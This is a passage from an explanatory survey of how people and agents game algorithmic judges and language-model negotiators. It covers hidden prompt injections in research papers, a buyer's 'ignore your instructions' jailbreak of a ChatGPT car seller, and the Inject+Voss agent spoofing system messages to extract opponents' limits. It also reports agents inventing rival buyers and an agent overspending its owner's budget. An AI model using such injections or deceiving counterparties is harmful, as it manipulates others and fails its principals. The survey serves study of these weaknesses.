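Suppose a college gives £500 to every applicant who scores at least 60, and applicants can raise their scores for £25 a point without becoming better students. Someone who would otherwise score 50 spends £250 to gain £500, but someone who would score 35 doesn't spend the £625 needed. Everyone who would otherwise score above 40 gets the money.

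The college can respond by raising the threshold to 80. Only applicants with a natural score above 60 can then reach it for less than £500, so the money goes to the right people again. But an applicant with a natural score of 65 has to waste £375 to qualify.

Even this remedy fails if some applicants can raise their scores more cheaply than others, because no single threshold is right for both groups. With a threshold of 80, applicants who pay £10 a point will raise their scores to 80 if they start above 30, while those who pay £50 a point will do so only if they start above 70.

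Hardt and colleagues give a fast way to find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. They prove that the problem is NP-hard for costs in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve can be intractable, under a standard assumption in computer science.

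Some changes are real improvements rather than gaming. If applicants raised their scores by studying, the college would get better students and might be pleased. Hardt and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model because they judge each decision by the applicant's original features, so admitting a student who studied her way past the threshold would count as a mistake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, also leave out studying for a test, for the same reason.

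Keeping the rule secret is an unreliable defence, because rules leak and, as Hardt and colleagues note, outsiders can often work them out from the decisions, much as the Oslo day traders worked out Timber Hill's pricing. The model applies equally to a human official who follows a published rule. A program makes gaming more attractive mainly because its policy is usually fixed.

### Words that companies learned to avoid

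Investors increasingly use software to read the reports that American public companies must file. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied how companies responded. They estimated each company's machine readership from how often programs downloaded its filings and how much of its stock AI-equipped investors held.

Companies with more machine readers produced filings that software could process more easily, which helps investors and doesn't harm them. These companies also used fewer words that algorithms treat as negative. Replacing a word doesn't change a company's finances, so this looks more like gaming, unless the old wording had made them sound worse than they were.

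The best evidence that companies did this because of machine readers is how their wording changed after 2011, when Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that carry a negative meaning in financial writing. Programs could use the list to score a report's tone. In the 2020 working paper, Cao and colleagues compared words that algorithms treat as negative with words that only dictionaries meant for human readers treat as negative. After the list came out, companies with many machine readers avoided the first group more than the second.

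This comparison is called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, listed words fall from 2.0% to 1.6% of the text at companies with many machine readers, and from 2.0% to 1.9% at companies with few. The first group's fall is 0.3 percentage points larger, which is the estimated effect of machine readership. Comparing the two falls removes the effect of anything that changed every company's tone equally, such as an economic recovery.

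The timing matters because companies could hardly have tailored their reports to the list before it existed. If they had just become more cheerful, they would probably have cut both kinds of negative word. Any other explanation must account for a change that came after 2011, involved these particular words and was larger at companies with many machine readers. One possibility is that those companies also had more human analysts who knew the list. The published version also examines a second event, the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that takes account of a word's context, and the results again suggest that companies were responding to machine readers.

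Cao and colleagues also found a stronger effect among companies that needed outside finance, which had more to gain from a positive tone, and among those at less risk of lawsuits, which had less to lose. The cost-benefit rule in strategic classification predicts both results. In the working paper, voice-analysis software also rated companies with many machine readers as sounding more positive and excited.

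### Presenting oneself to an AI assessor

Companies could look up which words counted against them, but job applicants often know only that an AI will assess them and have to guess what it values. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, examined those guesses in 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In the controlled experiments, people described themselves before the assessor had done anything, so the differences in their descriptions are label effects.

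In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, they rated their approach as more analytical when the assessor was an AI (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Both differences are a little under half a standard deviation. They also expected the AI to emphasize analytical qualities much more than a person would (5.79 against 4.19).

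The effect was smaller when something was at stake. Goergen and colleagues had 1,789 applicants for a paid-research pool rank eight of their own qualities, four analytical and four intuitive. They then added up the ranks of the analytical qualities, so a total of 10 means the analytical qualities took the top four places and 18 means an even mix. The median was 18 among applicants who expected a human assessor and 16 among those who expected an algorithm. This difference is the same as moving one analytical quality ahead of two intuitive ones.

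A field test on Upwork, a freelancing website, found a similar pattern. Among 278 applicants for an event-planning job, those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves as more analytical, averaging 4.41 on a scale from intuitive to analytical, compared with 4.02 for the others. The researchers could not guarantee that applicants were assigned at random.

Two further experiments show that beliefs about the machine drive the effect. In one, with 2,321 people, some participants had to write why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. This group then ranked their qualities much as people did for a human assessor. In the other, with 2,370 people, some participants had to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. This group presented themselves as even less analytical than people did for a human assessor.

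Applicants also adjust their answers for human assessors, but less than for an AI. In an experiment that included a group with no assessor, people rated their analytical approach at 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 for a person and 5.85 for an AI. The increase over no assessment was more than twice as large for the AI as for the person. If an employer had accepted everyone above 6, 27% of participants would have passed with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Some of those cases probably reflect ordinary variation, because people gave the two answers at least four days apart.

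In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, de Bellis says people become "analytical, rule-compliant, predictable" and lose their humanity. The experiments support a weaker claim, because they mainly measured how analytical people said they were, and the shifts were small to moderate.

Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City require employers to disclose AI assessment, which could make the effect more common. Telling applicants that a human makes the final decision weakens the effect but does not remove it. Employers could also explain which qualities the AI scores highly, which would correct applicants' mistaken guesses but also show them what to exaggerate.

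### Hidden instructions in research papers

When a language model reads a document, the author can try to influence the model without improving the text. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, quotes a news report on research papers, mostly in computer science, that contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to assess them favourably. He notes that job applicants had already tried this with CVs.

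This is pure gaming, since the change takes almost no effort and doesn't affect the paper's quality. It also exploits the fact that a language model, unlike a word-counting program, may treat part of a document as an instruction to follow. The same weakness can cause trouble when such models negotiate.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had banned its 2025 reviewers from writing reviews with language models, so instructions hidden in papers could only affect reviewers who broke the rules. ICML still called such instructions scientific misconduct. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it compared hiding them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. It made an exception for hidden text meant only to detect AI-written reviews.

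The next year, the organisers used that exception themselves. They put hidden instructions into every paper submitted to ICML 2026 to detect reviews written by language models. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that this caught 506 reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to. Many of them had also submitted papers, and the conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. ICML says that a person checked every flagged case.

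NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, adopted the method for 2026 and drew objections. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found an instruction in a paper he was reviewing and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put it there. He argued that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews that colleagues had copied from a chatbot.

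Like secret scoring rules, the traps work less well once people know about them. Auer found the text because he had converted the file to another format, and the NeurIPS organisers would not discuss details of the method for fear of making it less effective. A reviewer who knows about the trap can look for it or rewrite the model's output. The count of 506 reviewers is therefore probably too low, and most of those counted were probably careless.

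### A scoring rule that anticipates manipulation

In Kenya, many people borrow through apps that base lending decisions partly on how applicants use their phones. These lenders can hardly forbid customers to make more phone calls, whereas a conference can forbid hidden text. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for months and then took $30,000 in a day.

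The researchers built a similar app and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app predicted characteristics such as income or intelligence from people's phone use and paid them according to the predictions. The researchers wanted to compare a standard rule, which assumes that people will go on behaving as before, with one that allows for their reaction.

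To predict that reaction, the researchers recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. They then offered random rewards for single behaviours, such as sending texts, to measure how easily people changed them. Their model assumes that changing a behaviour by d units costs ½cd², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. If the rule pays β per unit, a person gains βd − ½cd², which is highest at d = β/c.

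For texts sent, c was about 0.035 US cents. High earners tended to send fewer texts, so the standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents per text. A typical participant who knew this should send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395/0.035), with no change in income. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, so the predicted drop is about three texts a week.

If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the rule could correct for it. Manipulation does harm because some people can do it more easily than others, as with the college applicants who paid £10 or £50 a point. The tenth of participants who were best at manipulation found it at least twice as easy as the worst tenth. Lenders often respond to manipulation by retraining the rule on new data, but in one of the researchers' simulations the retrained rule alternated between relying heavily on an easily changed behaviour and almost ignoring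 it.

In the last phase, the researchers randomly assigned people to a standard or robust rule. They told some only what the app was trying to predict and gave others the formula, along with an interactive calculator for working out their pay. The table shows the typical error in weekly payments across all the characteristics they tried to predict:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
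| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rewards, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rewards, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule, so it avoided 59% of that increase. But it was about 2% less accurate when nobody had a reason to manipulate it. When its formula was secret, it did slightly better than the standard rule, though that difference could be due to chance.

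Measuring how easily people can change each behaviour costs more, since it took weeks of paid experiments. As a cheaper alternative, Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The guesses matched the experimental measurements only loosely (a correlation of 0.30). In simulations, rules based on the guesses did much better than the standard rule for one of two characteristics and about the same for the other.

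When people had to guess the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could see it. Like Goergen and colleagues' applicants, the people who had to guess knew that a program was judging them but didn't know its criteria.

The rules were crude. Each used at most three behaviours, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. The typical error was about as large as the average payment. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure was 5% and not statistically significant, so the evidence for an advantage comes from pooling all the characteristics. The method also requires a list of behaviours for which researchers can measure how hard each is to change. Such a list would be far harder to draw up for a CV or a research paper than for calls and texts.

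## Detecting and excluding bots in online games and on websites

Programs that visit a poker site or an online shop are seldom identified as bots, whereas employers tell job applicants that an AI will assess them. The site's operator therefore has to work out which visitors are machines, as some Diplomacy players tried to do. The operator sees much more than those players did, and it can close an account or refuse to serve a page.

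### How operators recognise a program

No single sign is conclusive, because people sometimes behave like programs:

| Signal | What suggests a program | Who else might look like that |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Very regular gaps between actions, or play around the clock | Several people sharing an account |
| Repetition | The same route, bet or click in the same situation | Someone following a memorised strategy |
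| Device and connection | A browser whose technical details don't match what it claims to be | Someone using privacy software |
| Patterns across accounts | Many accounts that play almost identically | Students of the same coach |
| Challenges | Failing a puzzle that most people find easy | Someone with poor eyesight |

Puzzles of this kind, known as CAPTCHAs, have become less useful as AI has learned to solve them. Newer versions often check cursor movements and browsing history instead of showing a puzzle. Some websites make the visitor's computer do a short calculation before they send the page. Visiting millions of pages then takes more computing time, but the calculation doesn't distinguish a person from a program.

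In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built test websites with various defences and sent six language-model agents to them. An agent succeeded if it submitted a form containing a code that the page had generated for that visit. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could still tell all six from people, and from each other, by combining details of the network connection, the request and the browser. Trying to disguise an agent often made it easier to recognise, probably because the disguise created mismatches between these details.

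The human data in that comparison came from the researchers' own computers. Real visitors use a much wider range of devices and settings, so a site that relied on the same signals would probably mistake more people for bots.

A site can also identify which model is behind an agent. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models look things up on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script recorded their clicks, scrolls and key presses. Their classifier scored 96% for the model it identified best and 45% for the one it identified worst, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Adding random pauses between actions lowered the scores, but retraining the classifier on examples with pauses largely restored them. The classifier did little better than chance when the same models ran in different browser-control software, unless its training had included examples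 from both kinds of software.

Knowing which model an agent uses can help someone exploit it. A dishonest shop could look up tricks known to work on that model or test new ones on it in private, much as the researchers who attacked KataGo practised on a copy.

### False alarms when bots are rare

Suppose a site has 10,000 accounts, of which 200 are bots. Its test catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 190 bots and 98 of the 9,800 people, so about a third of the flagged accounts belong to people. The same test gives very different results when bots are rarer or more common:

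| Bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 100 | 84% |
| 200 | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |

Fayolle and colleagues cite estimates that bots make up 30% to 50% of all web traffic, so a simple filter can work well on anonymous visits. It would do worse among paying customers if few of them were bots.

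With 200 bots on the site, 95% of flagged accounts would be bots only if the site wrongly flagged no more than about one person in a thousand. A second, equally accurate test could help. If its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 180 bots and one person would fail both tests. But the errors are often related. Someone with an unusual browser may fail both tests on every visit.

The right response also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Banning all 288 accounts does more good than harm only if wrongly banning a person is less than about twice as bad as leaving a bot in place (190/98 = 1.9). An extra check for the same 288 users would take the innocent ones a minute. Human staff could also review 288 accounts much more easily than 10,000.

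### Bans, refunds and players' investigations

Blizzard, which runs World of Warcraft, introduced detection software called Warden and banned users of Glider, a program that played the game for them. Glider's maker, MDY, altered the program to avoid detection. According to a 2010 judgment by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Blizzard received 465,000 complaints about bots between December 2004 and March 2008 and spent $940,000 a year responding to them.

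The complaints show how much players minded bots, but they don't give a reliable count of them, because several people can report the same account and some reports are wrong. The court held that using a bot broke the player's contract with Blizzard but did not infringe Blizzard's copyright. MDY was still liable for selling a tool that got around Warden.

Poker bots take money directly from other players, so operators may also pay refunds. The site partypoker announced in 2019 that it had closed 277 bot accounts in a few months and distributed more than $700,000 from them to affected players. That averages over $2,500 an account, so a player wrongly identified as a bot could lose a lot of money.

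Players also look for bots. In 2015, members of an online poker forum compared a group of accounts on the poker site PokerStars and found that their playing statistics were almost identical. One player's statistics prove little, but when many accounts make the same unusual choices equally often, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

To detect bots this way, players need detailed records of past hands, which skilled players also use to find weaker players' habits. Later in 2019, partypoker made everyone choose a new screen name and stopped letting players download records of their hands. These changes protected casual players from being studied, but critics objected that they would also make bots harder for players to spot.

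A poker player who suspects an opponent is a bot can report it, leave the table, or test it by repeating an odd bet to see whether its response ever changes. Leaving makes sense if the bot is strong, but continuing to play against a weak one can be more profitable than reporting it. Players therefore have less reason to help the operator catch weak bots than strong ones.

Operators can also set traps. Valve, which runs Dota 2, announced in February 2023 that it had banned more than 40,000 accounts after hiding data in the game that only cheating software read. The accounts belonged to people using forbidden tools rather than to programs playing alone, but the method works for both. Honest players cannot trigger such a trap, so it avoids most of the false alarms in the example above.

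### Blocking and decoy pages on the web

Websites traditionally turn programs away with a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages they should not visit. Compliance is voluntary. A site can also block visitors by the name their software sends, but a program can send a false name.

Site owners may want to keep programs out because automated visits use up server capacity and bring in little advertising revenue, and because AI companies may use the content to train models without permission. But the same owners may welcome an agent that is looking to buy something, so blocking every program can cost them sales.

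About a fifth of websites use Cloudflare's services, which include a trap for bots called AI Labyrinth. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (Cloudflare, 2025) explains that when a site blocks a bot, the bot's operator learns to try something else. So when Cloudflare suspects a bot of collecting content against a site owner's wishes, it adds links to the page that are hidden from people. The links lead to a series of AI-generated pages, which waste the bot's time and computing power. Cloudflare says the pages contain real scientific facts, to avoid spreading misinformation, but nothing from the site itself.

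The maze also helps Cloudflare detect bots. Cloudflare assumes that no person would follow four links into it, and uses the behaviour of programs that do to recognise them on other sites. A person wrongly suspected of being a bot should notice nothing, so the maze is much less disruptive than a block. But an assistant mistaken for a scraper while fetching a page for someone might waste its user's time and money reading irrelevant pages.

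Others can use the same technique to deceive people. In October 2025 the security company SPLX showed that a website could serve people an ordinary page about an invented designer and AI tools a damning one, which the tools then repeated as fact. A user who opened the page to check would see only the ordinary version.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

In August 2025 Amazon detected an AI agent shopping in its store through customers' accounts. The agent was part of Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) complained that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked the agent, and according to the letter, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got past the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the agent identified itself.

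Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves and to respect its decision about whether to let them in. It said Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and didn't let customers add items to a delivery already on its way. Kaba also cited the cost of repeatedly tracking Comet down and reports that attackers could hijack it.

Perplexity replied that an assistant working at a customer's request should have the same permissions as the customer. In a blog post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, the company compared Amazon's position to denying people the right to hire help. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business, since sponsored results have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the requested product.

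Both sides have a point. A customer who sends a human assistant to a shop doesn't expect the shop to turn the assistant away, but a software agent, unlike a human assistant, can serve thousands of customers at once and send pictures of their accounts to an outside company. Amazon objects to shopping agents that it can't control, even if they shop well, but not to shopping agents in general. It has its own, called Buy for Me, which Futurism reports can also look for products on other companies' sites.

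Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold and then overturned it on 4 August.

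The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. The court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), explains that Comet runs on the customer's own machine. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. Judge Smith concluded that the customer was using Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, so Perplexity had probably not "accessed" them in the legal sense.

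Smith added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary customers into accomplices. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. One of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, but not Amazon's.

The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites, according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

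The ruling does not give agents a general right to enter. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable on different facts or under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out.

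Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on the facts then before the court.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the assistant could use passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google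 and OpenAI too.

This policy gives developers a reason to hide their agents, since an agent that identifies itself is the easiest to block. People who delegated to ChatGPT in Dvorak and colleagues' bargaining experiment had a similar reason to hide that they had done so. If agents don't identify themselves, Amazon would have to rely on the signals described above. If few of its customers use agents, many of those it stops could be people doing their own shopping.

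## Language-model agents as sellers and negotiators

Amazon can block other companies' shopping agents, but people who want something a language model is selling have to bargain with it. They have found tactics that would fail with a human seller.

### Haggling with ChatGPT over a car

*Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023) described an early test at a public event in central Europe. Visitors tried to buy an imaginary used car as cheaply as they could from ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They knew the seller was a machine and that similar cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000. The model, instructed to negotiate hard and agree on a fair price, opened at $45,000.

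About 60% of the 41 negotiations ended in a deal. The average price was about $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300, so people paid very different amounts for much the same thing. About one in ten got the price below $10,000, and one got the car for nothing.

The model responded to ordinary haggling with small concessions and often proposed meeting in the middle. It did much worse when buyers made things up. When one buyer said the car had no airbag, the model offered it for $3,000. The buyer repeated the sentence, and the model lowered the price to $2,000. The person who got the car for free had told the model to ignore its instructions and play a character in a story where giving the car away would prevent a disaster. In a trial before the event, a tester bargained the price down to about 21 francs. The model then agreed to deduct 400 francs for tyres the tester didn't want and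 offered to pay the difference.

Not everything worked. The model ended the conversation when one buyer threatened to beat it up, and it turned down an aeroplane as payment.

The set-up made lying unusually easy. The model had no facts about the car, so it invented the make and age and had nothing to check a buyer's complaints against. Its instructions also set no minimum price. Since nobody haggled with a human seller, the experiment can't show how much of this behaviour was a reaction to the machine label. A machine label did lower people's offers in the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, and few people would expect a human seller to lower the price twice for the same missing airbag.

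### Anthropic's office shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, selling real goods with real money at stake. Under the name Claudius, it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service.

Claudius's customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to get it to misbehave. It refused to give instructions for making harmful substances, but it was bad at protecting its profits. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and others then used those discounts to argue down prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee's light-hearted request for a tungsten cube had started a trend for metal objects, which Claudius priced without checking what they cost. It lost the most money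 by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate made up 99% of its customers. When the employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Customers who knew this had little reason to take a refusal as final.

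Anthropic's December 2025 update on *Project Vend* describes a second phase, in which the shop's agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Money-losing weeks largely disappeared.

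Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop an item's whole price, where a discount cost only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money despite the chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

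The drop in discounts probably overstates how much harder Claudius had become to exploit, because customers had also grown tired of asking and moved on to other tricks. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius later announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until someone told them that American law bans onion futures.

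Anthropic thinks many of these problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so did business like a friend who wants to be nice. That would also explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo kept accepting complaints about an imaginary car. Better tools helped Claudius deal with honest customers but didn't help it work out which customers were honest.

Employees of an AI company are unusual shoppers because they know a lot about how models fail. They could also see each other's successes on Slack, and many were trying to fool the model for fun. Wall Street Journal reporters also found ways to get free goods when Anthropic let them run the same tests. Both phases used models from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the shop's record is weak evidence of how easily customers could fool a model from late 2026.

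### Agents trading for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put agents on both sides of the sale. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

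Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, only one of which counted. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were roughly 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

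People with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. People who don't realise they are getting worse deals have no reason to switch to a better agent or change its instructions.

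Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a smaller gap in simulated retail bargaining, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than when the agents were evenly matched. It also describes an agent that ignored its budget and agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user had hoped to spend $500, a mistake that a seller can profit from without clever tactics.

The agents in Project Deal worked alone, but many owners will want to supervise theirs. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games, using eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In some runs the agent had only a written description of its owner's preferences. In others it could consult the owner, played by another language model, and needed the owner's consent to a deal.

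Having an owner present raised that side's earnings by 13.7% on average. The gain was largest when the two sides were bargaining over a single sum of money, so that one side's gain was the other's loss. The gain was 7% when the owner took part only in the opening consultation, and there was none when the owner gave no guidance. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception, with an average gain of only 1.7%, which was not statistically significant.

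Agents with an owner present also misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often. Some threatened to turn to rival buyers who did not exist. This happened even when the owner sent only neutral messages, and it was unrelated to how much the agent earned. Pan and colleagues used a language model to identify the misbehaviour, so the exact rates depend on that model's judgement. Opponents cannot see the owner's conversation with the agent, so someone who has learned how an agent bargains on its own may misjudge it when its owner is involved.

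### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

Project Deal's participants could also tell their agents how to bargain, but these instructions made little difference. Agents told to bargain aggressively did not sell more items or buy at lower prices. They sold at higher prices, but mostly because their owners had asked for more in the first place.

Instructions mattered much more in a competition that Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues organised at MIT and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). The 278 participants wrote instructions for 451 agents, which held 180,098 negotiations with each other. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so differences in their results came from the instructions. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

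The organisers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions separately for warmth (being friendly and sympathetic) and dominance (being assertive and firm), so an agent could be high on both. Warm agents earned more overall because they reached agreement more often, and the agents they dealt with rated the experience more highly. But in the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones.

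A warm agent can average more points than a cold one even if it gets less from each deal, because it reaches deals more often. An agent in these negotiations got 500 points if it failed to reach a deal. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 95% of the time and gets 1,900 points from each, while a cold agent reaches a deal only 80% of the time but gets 2,000. The warm agent averages 0.95 × 1,900 + 0.05 × 500 = 1,830 points, and the cold one averages 0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 500 = 1,700.

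Dominance helped agents get a better price for the chair, even counting the negotiations that failed, but extreme dominance backfired. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent told to win by ruthless tactics, whose counterparts routinely walked away. A more successful agent, Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal.

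Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, concludes that people who are rude to a negotiating bot because it has no feelings may be hurting themselves. That is plausible, but both sides in the competition were agents, so it didn't test how people fare against bots. People also chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it can't walk away.

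The difference from Project Deal could come from the models, since Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 may react less to tone than GPT-4o-mini. It could also come from the instructions, because the competitors spent days refining theirs, while Anthropic's employees mentioned a bargaining style in a short interview. Project Deal's sample of 69 people is also too small to rule out a modest effect of bargaining style.

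### Messages that another agent reads as instructions

Inject+Voss, one of the agents that claimed the most value at MIT, used a tactic that would be useless against most people. It sent its opponents messages that looked as if they came from the system running the negotiation. These messages got the opponents to disclose the offers they planned to make, including their final one. When an opponent later proposed anything worse than that final offer, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept such terms, a question borrowed from the negotiation expert Chris Voss.

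This is prompt injection, the same technique as the hidden instructions in research papers. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the other side's messages as text, and it has learned to follow instructions in text. Unless its developers have trained it to keep track of who wrote what, it may follow an opponent's instructions as if they came from its owner. A person who got the same message would probably see it as an improper request from a rival.

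Knowing the other side's limit is a large advantage in a negotiation. Suppose a seller will accept any price above $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle at $80. A buyer who has learned the seller's limit can hold out for just over $60 and keep almost all of the $40 between their limits, which the two would otherwise have shared.

This hurt Inject+Voss's ratings. It finished in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on its opponents, which counted towards the final ranking. In a single sale between strangers, a poor impression might not matter. But a company that reads its agent's transcripts would see what had happened and could refuse to deal with that opponent again. The competition tested only one-off negotiations, so it could not measure the effect of losing future deals.

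The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared before each negotiation by working through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities. It also had instructions not to reveal this reasoning to its opponents. It did well on every measure, including the impression it made, so an agent in this contest could succeed without tricking its opponents.

Private information does not always help a language model this much. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents negotiating over several issues information about what the other side cared about. The agents understood this information early on, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. They often conceded what the other side wanted without getting something valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the result. An opponent's lowest price is easier to use than its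 priorities, since the agent only has to refuse any worse price. The results suggest that someone bargaining with such an agent could gain just by opening with an ambitious offer.

Models have since become better negotiators in other respects, although *LLM Rationalis?* found that four models adapted to their opponents less than people did, and that newer models were no better. *PieArena* (2026) reports that leading models now match business-school students, based on 167 human negotiation sessions and over 25,000 between agents. But an agent could bargain hard with honest opponents and still obey an injected instruction. Claudius became much better at ordinary business while employees were still fooling it. The success of Inject+Voss against GPT-4o-mini in early 2025 doesn't establish that the leading models of late 2026 are also vulnerable.

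### Models that are told they face other AIs

Language models also change their play when told that their opponents are machines. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play the guessing game in which the winner is closest to two thirds of the average. Each model played 50 times against opponents described as humans, 50 against "other AI models" and 50 against "AI models like you". There were no actual opponents, so any difference came from the description alone.

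These are the median guesses of five of the models, from October 2025:

| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
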